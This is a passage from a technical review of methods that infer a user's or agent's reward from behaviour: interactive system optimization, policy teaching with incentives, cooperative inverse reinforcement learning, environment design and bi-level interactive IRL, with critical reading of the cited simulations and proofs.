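With 32 successors, an arbitrary reward would concentrate users on a few states. About half the time, at least one of the four actions would then lead to a rewarded state, and a user looking one step ahead would get around 2.3, close to the 2.45 that ISO reached with optimal users. With 8 successors, the result for an arbitrary reward should fall between those for 2 and 32. ISO reached 4.04 there, which is hard to explain unless the inferred reward was useful.

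The same reasoning may explain why, in 2020, the value rose in all three versions even when adversarial users produced 60% of the sessions. Most of the evidence is misleading at that share, so one would expect the system to get worse, and in the 2018 test the tipping point after one round was at about 50%. With 2 successors, the 2020 value reached 3.71, almost exactly the estimate for a system that ignores what users want. I would not count this rise as evidence that ISO can learn from such users.

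Wrong actions at single steps do less harm than adversarial sessions. If users choose the best action 40% of the time and spread their mistakes evenly, each of the other three actions gets 20%. The best action is still the most common one, so the log is still evidence of what users want. This fits the results with 8 successors, where the value was 3.83 with 60% wrong actions and 3.41 with 60% adversarial sessions.

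The older test is in some ways better evidence that the inference works. When any state can follow any other, an exact optimizer makes every action lead to the state with the highest estimated reward. If the estimates were random, that state would be a good one in only a quarter of systems, and the average value would be $0.25 + 0.25 \times 4 = 1.25$. This is lower than the initial 1.78, so predictability alone would not have helped. Li and colleagues reached 3.95 with optimal users and 3.36 when 40% of sessions were adversarial. Reaching these values would have required real information about the reward. When all sessions were adversarial, the value fell to 1.66.

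### No comparison with a hand-made objective

The case for ISO is that hand-made objectives rarely match what users experience. Neither paper compares it with one.

An obvious alternative to maximum entropy IRL would be to count how often users visit each state and treat the count as its reward. This is about as crude as counting clicks, but it might work fairly well because these users head for the rewarded states. Maximum entropy IRL fits its weights to the same counts, but it should better handle states that users pass through only on the way to more rewarding ones. The simulations could have measured how large this advantage is, to weigh it against the extra computation.

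Such a comparison would also need to include objectives that a competent designer might choose. The system's 64 states are unlabelled, so a designer can know nothing useful about them, and the test can't show whether inference beats domain knowledge. At best, it can show that inference works when no such knowledge is available.

### The neural-network test

Li and colleagues tested the neural-network version with states described by 50 continuous numbers and users who could choose among 10 actions. They applied adversarial IRL to 20,000 sessions per round, ran three rounds on five randomly initialized systems, and varied the strength of the penalty on large changes.

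Li and colleagues tested the parts of the loop separately. First they gave the optimizer both the true reward and the true user policy, then they replaced the reward with the inferred one, and finally they replaced the user policy as well. Only the last version matches what ISO would have to do with real logs. The system improved in all three, and generally improved more when the penalty was weaker. At the two weaker penalties, the true reward led to higher returns than the inferred one after two rounds. At the strongest penalty it didn't, and they suspect the penalty disturbed the training.

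The true reward in these runs was the average of the squares of the 50 numbers, so it rose whenever the numbers moved away from zero in either direction. An optimizer with a badly wrong reward could therefore still help users if it pushed the states towards extreme values. A random-reward control would be useful here too.

Li and colleagues then replaced this formula with a randomly initialized network. The gains from inferred rewards shrank, and in some runs the average return dropped after the first round. They attribute this to the initial system's random behaviour, which gives users little opportunity to show what they want. They add that real people have more coherent preferences and that companies test their systems before releasing them. That is reasonable, but it means the loop depends on someone having already built a decent system by other means.

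### No test with real users

The simulated users are easier to optimize for than real users would be. They all have the same reward, which never changes. They also adapt fully to every new system before the next log begins, up to 120 times in a row. People would need time to relearn a search engine after each change, and many would stop using it if it kept changing.

Li and colleagues acknowledge a gap between their simulations and real applications. They write that a reliable reward requires many high-quality sessions, which may be expensive, and that adversarial IRL is hard to train on complex real behaviour. Even with the oracle's perfect information, the tests with 2 and 8 successors took about 20 rounds to level off, or 300,000 sessions for a system with 64 states.

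Li's PhD thesis, from December 2020, repeats both simulations and concludes that objectives recovered from user interactions can be used to optimize a system. But it describes ISO as "more like a theoretical guideline" and moves on to dialogue systems, where it uses learned rewards without running the whole loop on real users. According to the last chapter, the need for many good sessions may be the main obstacle to using such rewards in real applications. The chapter suggests learning from existing logs alone, but notes that suitable methods were still at an early stage. A search for later tests of the complete loop with real users found none.

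## Policy teaching: learning an agent's reward by offering incentives

ISO learns only from what users do, so it can't correct a low estimate of a page that nobody visits. Someone who can pay users can test such an estimate by offering a payment for reaching the page. In the earlier example, action $a$ is worth 0.9 and action $b$ leads to page R only a tenth of the time. The user switches to $b$ once the payment for reaching R exceeds 6. Anyone who already knows the value of $a$ can work out from this that R is worth 3.

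Haoqi Zhang, David Parkes and Yiling Chen at Harvard developed a method of this kind in 2008 and 2009, a decade before ISO. In their setting, an *interested party* wants an agent to behave in a certain way but can't force it to. For example, parents want their child to come home after school instead of staying in the park, and can offer television time or snack money. They need to know how much the child likes the park only to work out what will bring the child home. The interested party therefore infers the agent's reward to steer its behaviour, whereas ISO infers a reward to serve the user.

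Zhang and Parkes (2008), in *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation*, call this problem policy teaching. It is a case of *environment design*, changing an agent's surroundings to influence what it does. They infer the reward from behaviour because they consider direct questions intrusive, and because a party that can't command the agent probably can't make it answer questions either.

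In *A General Approach to Environment Design with One Agent*, Zhang, Chen and Parkes give a general definition that allows the party's goal to depend on the agent's preferences, so an altruistic party could maximize the agent's own value. But their methods cover only goals that depend on the agent's decisions and on the change to the environment. With such a goal, the party can tell from the agent's behaviour whether it has succeeded. ISO can't check its success this way, because a log doesn't show how much users gained.

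### Steering with a known reward

Suppose first that the party knows the agent's reward $r$. It chooses a goal policy $\pi_g$ and attaches a payment $\Delta(s)$ to each state, and the agent then plans for $r + \Delta$. Zhang and Parkes (2008), in *Enabling Environment Design via Active Indirect Elicitation*, find the cheapest payments by solving

$$\min_{\Delta}\; V_\Delta(\text{start})$$

subject to

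$$(T_{\pi_g} - T_a)(I - \gamma T_{\pi_g})^{-1}(r + \Delta) \succeq \varepsilon, \qquad \Delta \succeq 0, \qquad V_\Delta(\text{start}) \le D_{\max}.$$

$V_\Delta(\text{start})$ is the expected discounted total of incentives that the agent collects by following the goal policy, and $D_{\max}$ is the spending limit. The first constraint is Ng and Russell's inequality with a small margin $\varepsilon$, applied in every state to every action other than the goal action. The margin prevents ties, which the agent might break by choosing an action other than the goal action.

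The party has fixed $\pi_g$ in advance, so the matrices contain only known numbers and every constraint is linear in $\Delta$. The problem is therefore a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. If there is no solution, either the party can't afford the behaviour or no payment for states alone can produce it. For example, with two states and the actions "stay" and "move", an agent can't strictly prefer to stay in both, since each state would have to be worth more than the other. Paying for actions as well as states removes this obstacle.

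*Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) still uses the payment model. Its leader makes side payments to several followers, each with its own decision process.

### Guess, offer and observe

When the party doesn't know the reward, Zhang and Parkes use a loop that they call *active indirect elicitation*:

1. Start with all rewards that fit the agent's present behaviour and for which some affordable payments would produce the goal policy.
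2. Guess one of these rewards, $\hat r$, and choose payments $\hat\Delta$ that would work if the guess were right.
3. Offer the payments and observe the agent's new policy, $\pi'$.
4. If $\pi'$ is the goal policy, stop.
5. Otherwise, add the inequalities that make $\pi'$ optimal for $r + \hat\Delta$, and guess again. If no candidate is left, report that no affordable payments will work.

Each failure rules out the guess behind it. Had $\hat r$ been the true reward, the agent would have strictly preferred the goal policy.

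Suppose an agent prefers $x$ to $y$ by an unknown amount $d$, and another party can pay it up to 8 to choose $y$. The party can ignore values of $d$ above 8, since it couldn't pay enough to overcome them. It guesses the middle of the remaining range and offers 4 (leaving out the small margin). The agent still picks $x$, so $d$ is at least 4. The party then offers 6, the middle of the new range, and the agent picks $y$. The loop stops, although the party knows only that $d$ lies between 4 and 6.

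That is enough for the party's purpose, but not for every purpose. Suppose a third option, $z$, is worth 5 less to the agent than $x$. If a designer had to withdraw $x$ and keep only one of the other two, they couldn't tell from the party's data which one the agent would prefer. The party may also be overpaying, because when the reward is unknown, Zhang and Parkes drop the requirement that the incentives cost as little as possible. *Incentive Decision Processes* (2012) focuses on that cost, and likewise notes that changing an agent's behaviour may not require fully identifying its reward.

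In this example, the party could have offered 8 at the start. It needs inference when one budget has to cover several decisions. Suppose the agent must give up 6 at one decision and 1 at another, and the party has 8 for both. An even split of 4 each fails at the first decision, but 6.5 and 1.5 would work. The party can tell from the agent's response to the even split that it should move money to the first decision.

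### How many offers it takes

The loop ends after a finite number of rounds, whichever candidates the party guesses. If the guess $\hat r$ were correct, the payments would make the goal policy better for the agent than the alternatives by at least $\varepsilon$, so they would also lead an agent with any reward close to $\hat r$ to the goal. If the agent doesn't adopt the goal policy, the party can therefore rule out a cube of rewards around $\hat r$, with one dimension per state. Only finitely many such cubes fit among rewards of limited size.

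Zhang and Parkes give the cubes a side of $\delta = \varepsilon(1-\gamma)/(2\gamma)$ and count $(R_{\max}/\delta)^{|S|}$ of them, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward and $|S|$ is the number of states. This bound is far too large to be useful. It is about $5 \times 10^{42}$ for $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\gamma = 0.7$, $R_{\max} = 1$ and 16 states.

Better guesses bring it down. All the constraints are linear, so the remaining candidates form a convex set, one without dents or holes. If the party guesses the set's centre of mass, a theorem by Branko Grünbaum guarantees that each failure removes at least $1/e$ of the volume, or about 37%. The number of rounds is then at most

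$$|S| \log_b \frac{R_{\max}}{\delta}, \qquad b = \frac{1}{1 - 1/e} \approx 1.58.$$

For the same 16 states, this comes to about 214. The bound grows logarithmically with the number of cubes and in proportion to the number of states.

Finding the exact centre of mass is intractable in many dimensions, but the average of randomly sampled candidates works with high probability. Zhang and Parkes expect sampling to be slow for large problems too, so they suggest a linear program that picks a guess well inside the candidate set, together with payments that leave a wide margin. In a simulated advertising network, where an advertiser wanted a publisher to use a particular arrangement of links, this method took about 10 rounds on average for up to 100 states.

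The same loop can change transitions instead of payments, but the logarithmic bound then needs more assumptions. Zhang and colleagues require that the set of candidates stays convex, that the party can compute where to cut it, and that all preferences very close to the agent's true ones are also possible. Even then, they guarantee only a result nearly as good as the best one that is robust to small errors in the estimated preferences.

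### The best behaviour that a budget can buy

Parents may have a reward of their own, rather than one exact route home in mind, and want the best behaviour they can get with limited incentives. This version of the problem is NP-hard even when they know the child's reward, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

The proof uses the knapsack problem, which is to pack the most valuable items without exceeding a weight limit. Zhang and Parkes construct an agent that decides item by item whether to take it. Taking an item costs the agent the item's weight, which the party must repay, and brings the party the item's value. Finding the best use of the budget is then the same as finding the best way to pack the knapsack. Suppose the budget is 8, one item costs 5 and is worth 6, and two others cost 4 and are worth 4 each. The first item has the most value per unit of cost, but buying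 it leaves too little for either of the others. The party does better with the other two, which are worth 8 together. The linear program doesn't help because its matrices depend on the goal policy, which the party has yet to choose.

Zhang and Parkes solve small cases with a mixed integer program, which adds a yes-or-no variable for each action in each state. Problems with 16 states took about 20 seconds on a computer of the time, and those with 20 states took four to seven minutes.

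When the reward is unknown, a successful offer no longer ends the loop, because a different offer might produce a better result. The party keeps the best payments found so far and considers only guesses that would allow an improvement of at least a set amount. Zhang and Parkes tested this on a simulated child who prefers to stop at the park. Their best rule for choosing guesses needed fewer than 7 rounds on average at every problem size, up to 16 states. The simulated child always planned perfectly, so the tests measure how quickly the search narrows, not whether the model fits real children.

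Policy teaching is also hard when the goal is only to rule out certain actions. In *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*, Banihashem, Singla and colleagues (2022) look for the smallest change to a known reward that keeps an agent away from forbidden actions. There can be exponentially many acceptable policies, and they prove that finding even an approximately smallest change is NP-hard, so they use a local search instead.

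### Mistakes, changing preferences and mixed populations

The loop requires an agent that plans optimally, has a fixed reward and ignores the effect of its behaviour on later offers. Zhang and Parkes admit that these assumptions are difficult to satisfy, but write that mild violations "do not pose major issues". They don't prove this, and the algorithm doesn't allow for error. If $d$ is 3 and the agent turns down an offer of 4 by mistake, the party concludes that $d$ is at least 4, and no later observation can correct this. In this case the party only overpays, but in a larger problem the inequalities could contradict one another, and the party would wrongly conclude that no incentive it can afford would work. With a probabilistic model of the agent, such as a Boltzmann-rational one, the mistake would make the true value less likely without excluding it. Zhang and Parkes leave a Bayesian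 version to future work.

The party must also know the transition function and the discount factor, and it must see what the agent would do in every state, including states the agent rarely reaches. *Policy Teaching Through Reward Function Learning* (Zhang, Parkes and Chen, 2009) relaxes the last requirement by extending the method to partial observations.

Preferences can change with experience, as when a student finds that checking answers is tedious. *Incentive Design for Adaptive Agents* (Chen, Kung and colleagues, 2011) studies an agent that revises its opinion of an action after each try. If the party offering incentives has a fresh budget in every period, its best plan is to keep offering the full budget for the desired action until the agent accepts. The agent will first try any action it prefers to the full offer, so paying for other actions can't make it accept sooner. Knowing how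 the agent's opinions will change wouldn't help either, so inference is unnecessary.

With a single budget for all periods, the same plan still gets the agent to choose the desired action once, as early as possible. Getting the agent to choose it repeatedly is much harder, because no algorithm without information about how the agent learns can guarantee any fixed fraction of what someone with that information would achieve.

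If an agent learns from past payments, its response to today's offer also reflects earlier ones, so halving the range, as in the example with $x$ and $y$, can give the wrong answer. Brian Hu Zhang, Yiling Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, solve this for agents with vanishing *regret*, meaning that their average shortfall against the best single action shrinks towards zero. In each round, the party lowers the payment for actions that the agent favours and raises it for the others. Over time, the average payments approach amounts that make all actions equally attractive to the agent. If the agent prefers $x$ to $y$ by 0.5, for example, the average payment for $y$ ends up 0.5 higher than for $x$.

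This method is slow. Ten times the precision takes about a hundred times as many rounds, and a lower bound shows that no method can improve on this rate for such agents. The party also learns all the differences in utility that affect the agents' choices before it starts steering. The 2025 paper leaves open whether steering could work without learning them all first. The 2008 loop already works without that step for a single agent that responds only to the current offer.

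The methods described so far also deal with the same agents in every round, but a website's users come and go. *Learning to Incentivize in Repeated Principal-Agent Problems with Adversarial Agent Arrivals* (2025) lets the type of agent change from round to round in any order. If the party doesn't know how the types respond and each agent takes the best offer, the party's total loss compared with the best fixed incentive can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, so it may never learn to do well. As with ISO, some randomness in behaviour helps the party learn. If the chance of each choice varies smoothly with the payment, the loss per round shrinks to zero.

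### Agents who bluff

An agent that knows the algorithm can misrepresent its preferences through its behaviour. Suppose $d$ is 3. An honest agent accepts the offer of 4 and gains 1 per round. A strategic agent refuses, waits for the offer of 6, and gains 3 per round from then on. Refusing is better for the agent if it values a gain in the next round at more than a third of the same gain now. A very patient agent would wait for an offer of 7.

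*Incentive Compatible Active Learning* (2020) treats such manipulation as a problem for active learning, where the learner chooses its questions, and not for passive learning. But passive observation doesn't prevent manipulation if the learner acts on what it infers. The music listeners did something similar when they avoided "liking" songs so that they wouldn't get more of the same.

Zhang and Parkes reply in a footnote that a simple rule can still teach a strategic agent the desired policy if the agent is patient enough and the policy is affordable. Zhang and colleagues explain why in a special case, where the party wants one particular behaviour and the agent prefers any of the party's changes to none. Such an agent may bluff, but it eventually complies because the payments would stop if the party gave up. The paper on value-based teaching leaves out strategic agents.

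Under this reply, the party can still reach its goal but may infer the wrong reward. In the example, the party gets $y$ but believes that $d$ is at least 4. This false belief costs the party some money, but it would make a system meant to serve the agent optimize for the wrong reward. Economists call the agent's extra gain an information rent, and *When the Agent Learns Too* (2023) considers how a selfish agent can increase it, even when the agent has to learn its own rewards as it goes.

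Wu, Zhong and Yang (2025), in *Learning to Lead*, try to make bluffing unprofitable. Their agent reports a private type in each round, may lie, and knows the party's algorithm. The party sees only the reports and its own rewards, and uses a delaying mechanism that exploits the agent's discounting of future rewards, which the party doesn't share. Over $T$ rounds, the party's total loss from having to learn grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$, so the loss per round tends to zero.

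In the example with $x$ and $y$, suppose the agent's discount factor is 0.9, and a refusal raises the offer from 4 to 6 only after a delay. By refusing, the agent loses 1 now and gains 2 more per round later. If the delay is 29 rounds, those later gains are worth only about 0.94 today, so the agent does better to accept. A more patient agent, with a discount factor of 0.99, would need a delay of 528 rounds. The patience that makes an agent comply in the earlier reply therefore makes its true preferences slower to learn.

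## A helper that learns its partner's goal while helping

In policy teaching, an agent can gain by bluffing because its goals differ from those of the party paying it. If a helper wants exactly what its partner wants, the partner has no reason to mislead it and may even accept a small loss to teach it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes this situation as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, which depends on the state, both players' actions and a parameter $\theta$ for what the human wants. The human knows $\theta$, while the robot starts with only a probability distribution over its possible values.

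### Planning over beliefs

The robot keeps a probability $b(\theta)$ for each value of $\theta$ and updates it whenever the human acts:

$$b'(\theta) \propto b(\theta)\,\pi^H(a^H \mid s, \theta).$$

The last factor is the probability that a human with goal $\theta$ would take that action. The robot plans over these beliefs as well as states, so an action's value includes the value of what the robot will learn before its next move.

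Suppose a robot can fetch one of two tools, and fetching the right one is worth 1. If both tools are equally likely to be the right one, fetching at once earns 0.5 on average. Waiting one step lets the robot see which tool the human reaches towards and earns 0.9 with a discount factor of 0.9, so the robot waits. If it were already 95% sure, it would fetch the tool immediately. The designer doesn't need a separate rule for when to watch and when to help, whereas ISO infers the reward and optimizes for it in separate steps of each round.

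The human plans too. In an example from the paper, the human makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot watches and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$, and the robot initially treats all values of $\theta$ from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49. A human who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one paperclip and one staple, worth 1. The robot would then make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. This loses 0.02 on the human's turn but gains 4.1 on the robot's. In the best pair of policies, the human makes one of each whenever $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 to 0.55.

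This is awkward for ordinary IRL, which assumes that people act as if no one were learning from them. Making one paperclip and one staple implies that $\theta$ is exactly 0.5 if the human ignores the robot, but only that it is near 0.5 if the human is teaching. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) calls it a distinctive feature of such games that the robot's new belief depends on the human's entire policy as well as on the action it observed.

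The 2016 paper also tested teaching in a simulated navigation task with 500 random rewards. The robot, which used maximum entropy IRL, estimated the reward better when the simulated human chose routes to teach it than when the human took the most rewarding route. In one example, the reward-maximizing human went straight to the best area and stayed there, while the teaching human also visited another good area. Experienced users may therefore violate the algorithm's assumption that they favour the most rewarding routes.

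### What the planning costs

When two players cooperate but observe different things, finding their best joint plan is usually so hard that general algorithms take doubly exponential time. The human-robot game is easier because the players' knowledge differs only in $\theta$. The 2016 paper shows that a single planner can solve it as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the actor can't see the full state. The number of hidden states is only the number of world states times the number of possible values of $\theta$.

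The planner still has many options to compare, because at each step it has to choose a rule that gives the human's action for every possible $\theta$. With 4 human actions and 10 values of $\theta$, there are $4^{10}$ such rules, or about a million. The solution also assumes that the human and robot have agreed on a joint plan beforehand, which the paper itself describes as infeasible in reality.

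*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a repeated version in which the human's preference can change from round to round. Its efficient algorithms let the human and assistant learn separately, and over time the two earn at least $1-1/e$ (about 63%) of the reward that the best fixed pair of policies would earn. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which most complexity theorists think is false. The assistant in this model sees the reward after each round, information that a search log lacks.

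A designer can avoid part of the difficulty by fixing a model of the human and looking only for the assistant's best response. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) did this in *AssistanceZero* for an assistant that helps build houses in Minecraft without knowing the plan. There were more than $10^{400}$ possible houses, compared with fewer than 20 possible goals in earlier work. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the assistant learned to do almost nothing, because most blocks that an uninformed assistant places are wrong and reduce the reward.

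AssistanceZero instead trains a network to predict rewards and the human's actions, and uses those predictions to search ahead. In simulation, the human model completed 70.8% of a house with 200 building actions when working alone, and 79.8% with 158 when the assistant helped. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant, and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. The designers had supplied a collection of houses to learn from, a rule that scores each block as right or wrong, and a model of how people build.

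### A helper that commits first

Kleine Büning and colleagues avoid planning over beliefs. At the start of each episode, their helper commits to a policy $\pi^1$ and reveals it to its partner, who knows the reward and plans a best response $\pi^2$. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game. To the partner, the helper's policy is simply part of the environment:

$$T_{\pi^1}(s' \mid s, b) = \sum_a \pi^1(a \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a, b).$$

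Here $a$ is the helper's action and $b$ is the partner's. Choosing a policy therefore amounts to choosing a transition function, as ISO's designers do. The partner maximizes the reward of the current episode and doesn't try to teach. Both players know $T$.

If the partner plays optimally and the helper can see its whole policy after each episode, the loop is as follows:

1. Commit to a policy.
2. Observe the partner's response in every state.
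3. Add Ng and Russell's inequalities for this response to those from all earlier episodes.
4. Choose a reward that satisfies all of them.
5. Find the best joint policy for that reward, and commit to the helper's half of it in the next episode.

The fourth step is a linear program. The helper gives each state a random weight and finds the feasible reward with the highest weighted sum, so it tries different corners of the feasible set in different episodes. It considers only non-negative rewards that add up to 1, which is enough because multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant doesn't change the best behaviour. If the program returns the constant reward, the helper draws new weights.

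The fifth step assumes the partner is optimal. If the guessed reward is right, the partner will do at least as well as it would by following its part of the helper's joint plan, so the helper can plan for both players and carry out only its own part.

### An environment that reveals the reward

Kleine Büning and colleagues prove that if the helper can create any transition function, there is one under which an optimal response in a single episode fits only the true reward $r^*$ and its *positive affine transformations*, $\lambda_1 r^* + \lambda_2$ with $\lambda_1 \ge 0$. Behaviour cannot reveal more than this about a reward.

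The construction is easier to follow with three pages: N, P and R, worth 0, 1 and 3. On every page, the partner has two options. The *even* option leads to each page with equal probability, and the *tilted* option has different probabilities on each page:

| Option | Chance of N | Chance of P | Chance of R | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even, on any page | 3/9 | 3/9 | 3/9 | 4/3 |
| Tilted, on page N | 1/9 | 6/9 | 2/9 | 4/3 |
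| Tilted, on page P | 5/9 | 0 | 4/9 | 4/3 |
| Tilted, on page R | 6/9 | 3/9 | 0 | 1/3 |

Suppose the partner always takes the even option. With N's reward set to 0, the choice on page N implies that R is worth at least three times as much as P, and the choice on page P implies that it is worth at most three times as much. R is therefore worth exactly three times as much as P. The choice on page R rules out rewards with the opposite order. The remaining possible rewards for N, P and R are all positive affine transformations of 0, 1 and 3.

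With $n$ states, the proof uses $n-1$ such comparisons in which both options are equally good under the true reward. It chooses them so that the differences between the options add up to zero. If the partner takes the even option every time, no difference can be negative, so all must be zero. These equations determine the true reward up to scale, sign and a constant, and one more comparison fixes the sign.

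The helper can't construct this table itself, because the probabilities depend on the true reward. The entries for pages N and P balance only because R is worth three times as much as P, and a helper that doesn't know this ratio can't work them out. The theorem therefore proves that a revealing environment exists but doesn't identify it.

The helper can use the construction to check a guess. Suppose it guesses that R is worth twice as much as P and builds the corresponding table. If the partner takes the even option on page N but the tilted one on page P, R is worth more than twice as much as P. The helper could then guess four times as much, and narrow the range much as the party offering payments did.

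The theorem guarantees that one optimal response is revealing, but because of the ties, the partner may give another that is not. With the correct table, the partner is indifferent on pages N and P, and could just as well take the tilted option on page P. Both choices would then imply only that R is worth at least three times as much as P.

Kleine Büning and colleagues call it a very strong assumption that a helper can set every transition probability, and few real helpers could. They also point out that a helper can cooperate perfectly without knowing the exact reward.

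### When the helper's losses fade

The linear-programming loop has a guarantee of its own. *Regret* is the difference between the value of the best commitment and the value of the one the helper made. Kleine Büning and colleagues prove that the loop's average regret goes to zero with probability 1 under these conditions:

- The partner always plays optimally and chooses at random between equally good policies.
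- If a guessed reward leads to a joint plan that is bad under the true reward, then the partner has an optimal response to the helper's half that would be suboptimal under the guess.

The second condition ensures that a harmful guess can be detected. The proof sorts all rewards into finitely many groups by which responses they make optimal. Each response that contradicts a guess rules out that guess's whole group. The result gives no rate, and the paper leaves regret bounds as an open question.

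The trap from the ISO example violates the second condition. There, action $a$ can lead to P or N, and action $b$ to R or N. Suppose the helper's guess ranks P first, N second and R last. It serves P after $a$ and N after $b$, so the partner picks $a$. This is the best response under both the guess and the true reward, so it doesn't rule out the guess, and the partner gets a reward of 1 when it could have had 3. The random weights may later produce a guess that ranks R first, and the helper would then serve R, but the proposition doesn't guarantee that this happens often enough.

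### A partner who makes mistakes

As in policy teaching, the inequalities assume that the partner makes no mistakes. For a Boltzmann-rational partner, Kleine Büning and colleagues therefore replace them with a probability distribution over rewards and over $\beta$, the partner's reliability. The helper plans with the averages of samples drawn from this distribution.

Planning also becomes harder, even when the helper knows the reward. Suppose the partner can take a prize worth 3 or go to a room where the helper gives it either 1 or nothing. An optimal partner takes the 3 either way. With $\beta = 1$ and no discounting, a partner who expects 1 in the room goes there 12% of the time, and the average reward is 2.76. If the helper commits to giving nothing, the room is less attractive, so the partner goes there only 5% of the time and the average rises to 2.86.

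But if the partner has already entered the room, giving it 1 is better, so no commitment is best from both starting points. Standard planning methods need a policy that is best from every state, and Kleine Büning and colleagues prove that one may not exist for Boltzmann-rational partners, or for partners who are usually optimal but sometimes act at random. Their approximate method plans as if such a policy existed, and keeps separate estimates of the reward the pair will actually get and the reward the partner expects. In their simulations, this did better than assuming an optimal partner, especially when the partner made many mistakes.

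### New environments or more data

Kleine Büning and colleagues tested the helper in two kinds of simulated problem. In Maze-Maker, the players move a cart through a 7-by-7 grid with locked doors between the cells. At every step, the helper unlocks two of the four doors around the cart, and the partner tries to move it. Three rewards, worth 1, 2 and 3, disappear when the cart reaches them. Only the partner knows where they are. The 49 positions and 8 combinations of remaining rewards give 392 states. The other problems have 200 states, four actions for each player, and random transitions and rewards.

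The baseline learner observed the partner responding only to the helper's initial, randomly chosen policy. With an optimal partner, the interactive helper had much lower regret than the baseline after a few episodes. With a Boltzmann-rational partner ($\beta = 10$), both learners observed one trajectory per episode. More trajectories from the original environment improved the reward estimate, but trajectories from new environments improved it much more. The paper reports regret only as curves, averaged over 5 runs for the optimal partner and 10 for the Boltzmann-rational one.

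These results are evidence for varying the environment, but they don't show whether the helper's way of choosing environments matters, because it wasn't compared with picking them at random.

Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made that comparison. (Kleine Buening is the same researcher under another spelling.) Here the learner doesn't help at all while it learns. It chooses environments in which an expert will demonstrate a task, and picks the one where its uncertainty about the reward could cost the most:

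$$\max_T \min_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_{R,T} - V^\pi_{R,T}\right].$$

The expression in brackets is what policy $\pi$ loses in environment $T$ if the reward is $R$, and the average is over the learner's current beliefs.

In the earlier results page example, the article is worth 1, and the learner thinks a new results page is equally likely to be worth 0 or 0.9. In the normal layout, clicking is best in both cases, so the possible loss is zero and the learner has nothing to gain from watching. In the layout where the link fails half the time, clicking is worth 0.5. Someone who knew the reward would get 0.5 or 0.9, or 0.7 on average, while the best policy without that knowledge gets 0.5. The loss is 0.2, so the learner chooses the faulty layout, where the expert's choice will show whether a new results page is worth 0 or 0.9. With real users, however, someone would have to put up with the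 broken link.

In a maze with three goals and strips of lava, the learner could move obstacles. It saw two demonstrations in each maze, and after three mazes it had found all the goals and most of the lava. In a fixed maze, the expert went only to the nearest goal. Randomly placed obstacles sometimes blocked the expert completely.

The larger tests used a continuous maze and three simulated bodies that learn to move. Each method inferred a reward from 50 demonstrations, then used it to train a new policy in ten unfamiliar environments. The table gives scores with standard errors, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 100.

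| Task | Chosen environments | Random environments | One environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 71 ± 2 | 53 ± 12 | 52 ± 7 |
| Hopper | 52 ± 4 | 56 ± 4 | 34 ± 4 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 ± 13 | 40 ± 11 | 16 ± 7 |
| Swimmer | 69 ± 12 | 53 ± 5 | 44 ± 8 |

Chosen environments worked better than a single environment on every task, but better than random environments on only two tasks. Those two leads were 18 and 16 points, with standard errors of about 12 and 13, so they may be due to chance. Variety seems to matter more here than careful selection. On Swimmer, copying the expert's actions scored 130, higher than any method that inferred a reward. Choosing environments also takes a lot of computation, because the number of policies the learner must train grows with the square of the number of rounds.

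### Partners whose goals differ

A car and a pedestrian at a crossing both need to avoid a collision, but they are going to different places. In *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization*, Mao, Liu and colleagues (2026) study a learner that can observe its own reward but has to infer its partner's. In *bi-level optimization*, the objective of one problem depends on the solution to a second, inner problem, which here is inferring the partner's reward. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that a Stackelberg commitment has the same form, because the leader maximizes its payoff given the follower's best response.

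Their algorithm, BISIRL, has one set of parameters, $\theta_e$, for the partner's inferred reward and another, $\theta_l$, for a model of the learner's own reward. Together, the two sets determine a joint policy for both players.

**The inner loop** infers the partner's reward. The learner plays its half of the joint policy with the real partner, records the trajectories, and adjusts $\theta_e$ to make them more likely, much as maximum entropy IRL does. It takes only a few steps per round, from one in each of the first 16 rounds to five by round 10,000.

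**The outer loop** adjusts $\theta_l$ to raise the reward the learner actually receives. Changing $\theta_l$ also changes what the inner loop would infer, and the outer loop's gradient, called the *hypergradient*, includes this effect. ISO, by contrast, treats the inferred reward as fixed while it optimizes. Mao and colleagues estimate the hypergradient by changing all the parameters slightly at random, so the amount of computation grows in proportion to trajectory length rather than its square.

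However, the hypergradient formulas in the paper's appendix hold the recorded trajectories fixed, so they don't account for how the real partner would react to a new policy. That reaction enters only when the learner collects the next trajectories. The appendix also derives the joint policy from the sum of the two rewards, as if the players were a team. If their goals were exactly opposed, the sum would be zero everywhere and the formula would make every action equally likely. This fits poorly with the aim of handling any combination of goals.

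Mao and colleagues prove that, if the reward models are smooth, the average squared size of the hypergradient is $O(1/\sqrt{K})$ after $K$ rounds of the outer loop. Making this bound ten times smaller therefore takes a hundred times as many rounds. A small hypergradient means that small changes to $\theta_l$ would hardly improve the learner's reward. A poor solution can also have a small hypergradient, and the theorem doesn't bound regret or the error in the inferred reward.

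For linear rewards, a corollary states that the gap in total reward between the partner's real policy and the learned copy shrinks like $1/\sqrt[4]{K}$. Its proof assumes, without showing why, that a shrinking hypergradient brings the two policies' average features closer together.

All four experiments are simulations. In one, two agents guard a landmark against an adversary. In another, two units fight an enemy in the strategy game StarCraft II, and the learner has to work out its teammate's goal. The other two involve a robot and a pedestrian at a crosswalk, and a defender and an attacker in a network of eight computers. The table gives the learner's average total reward. The fully informed method is given both players' rewards, and the shared-goal method treats the players' goals as identical.

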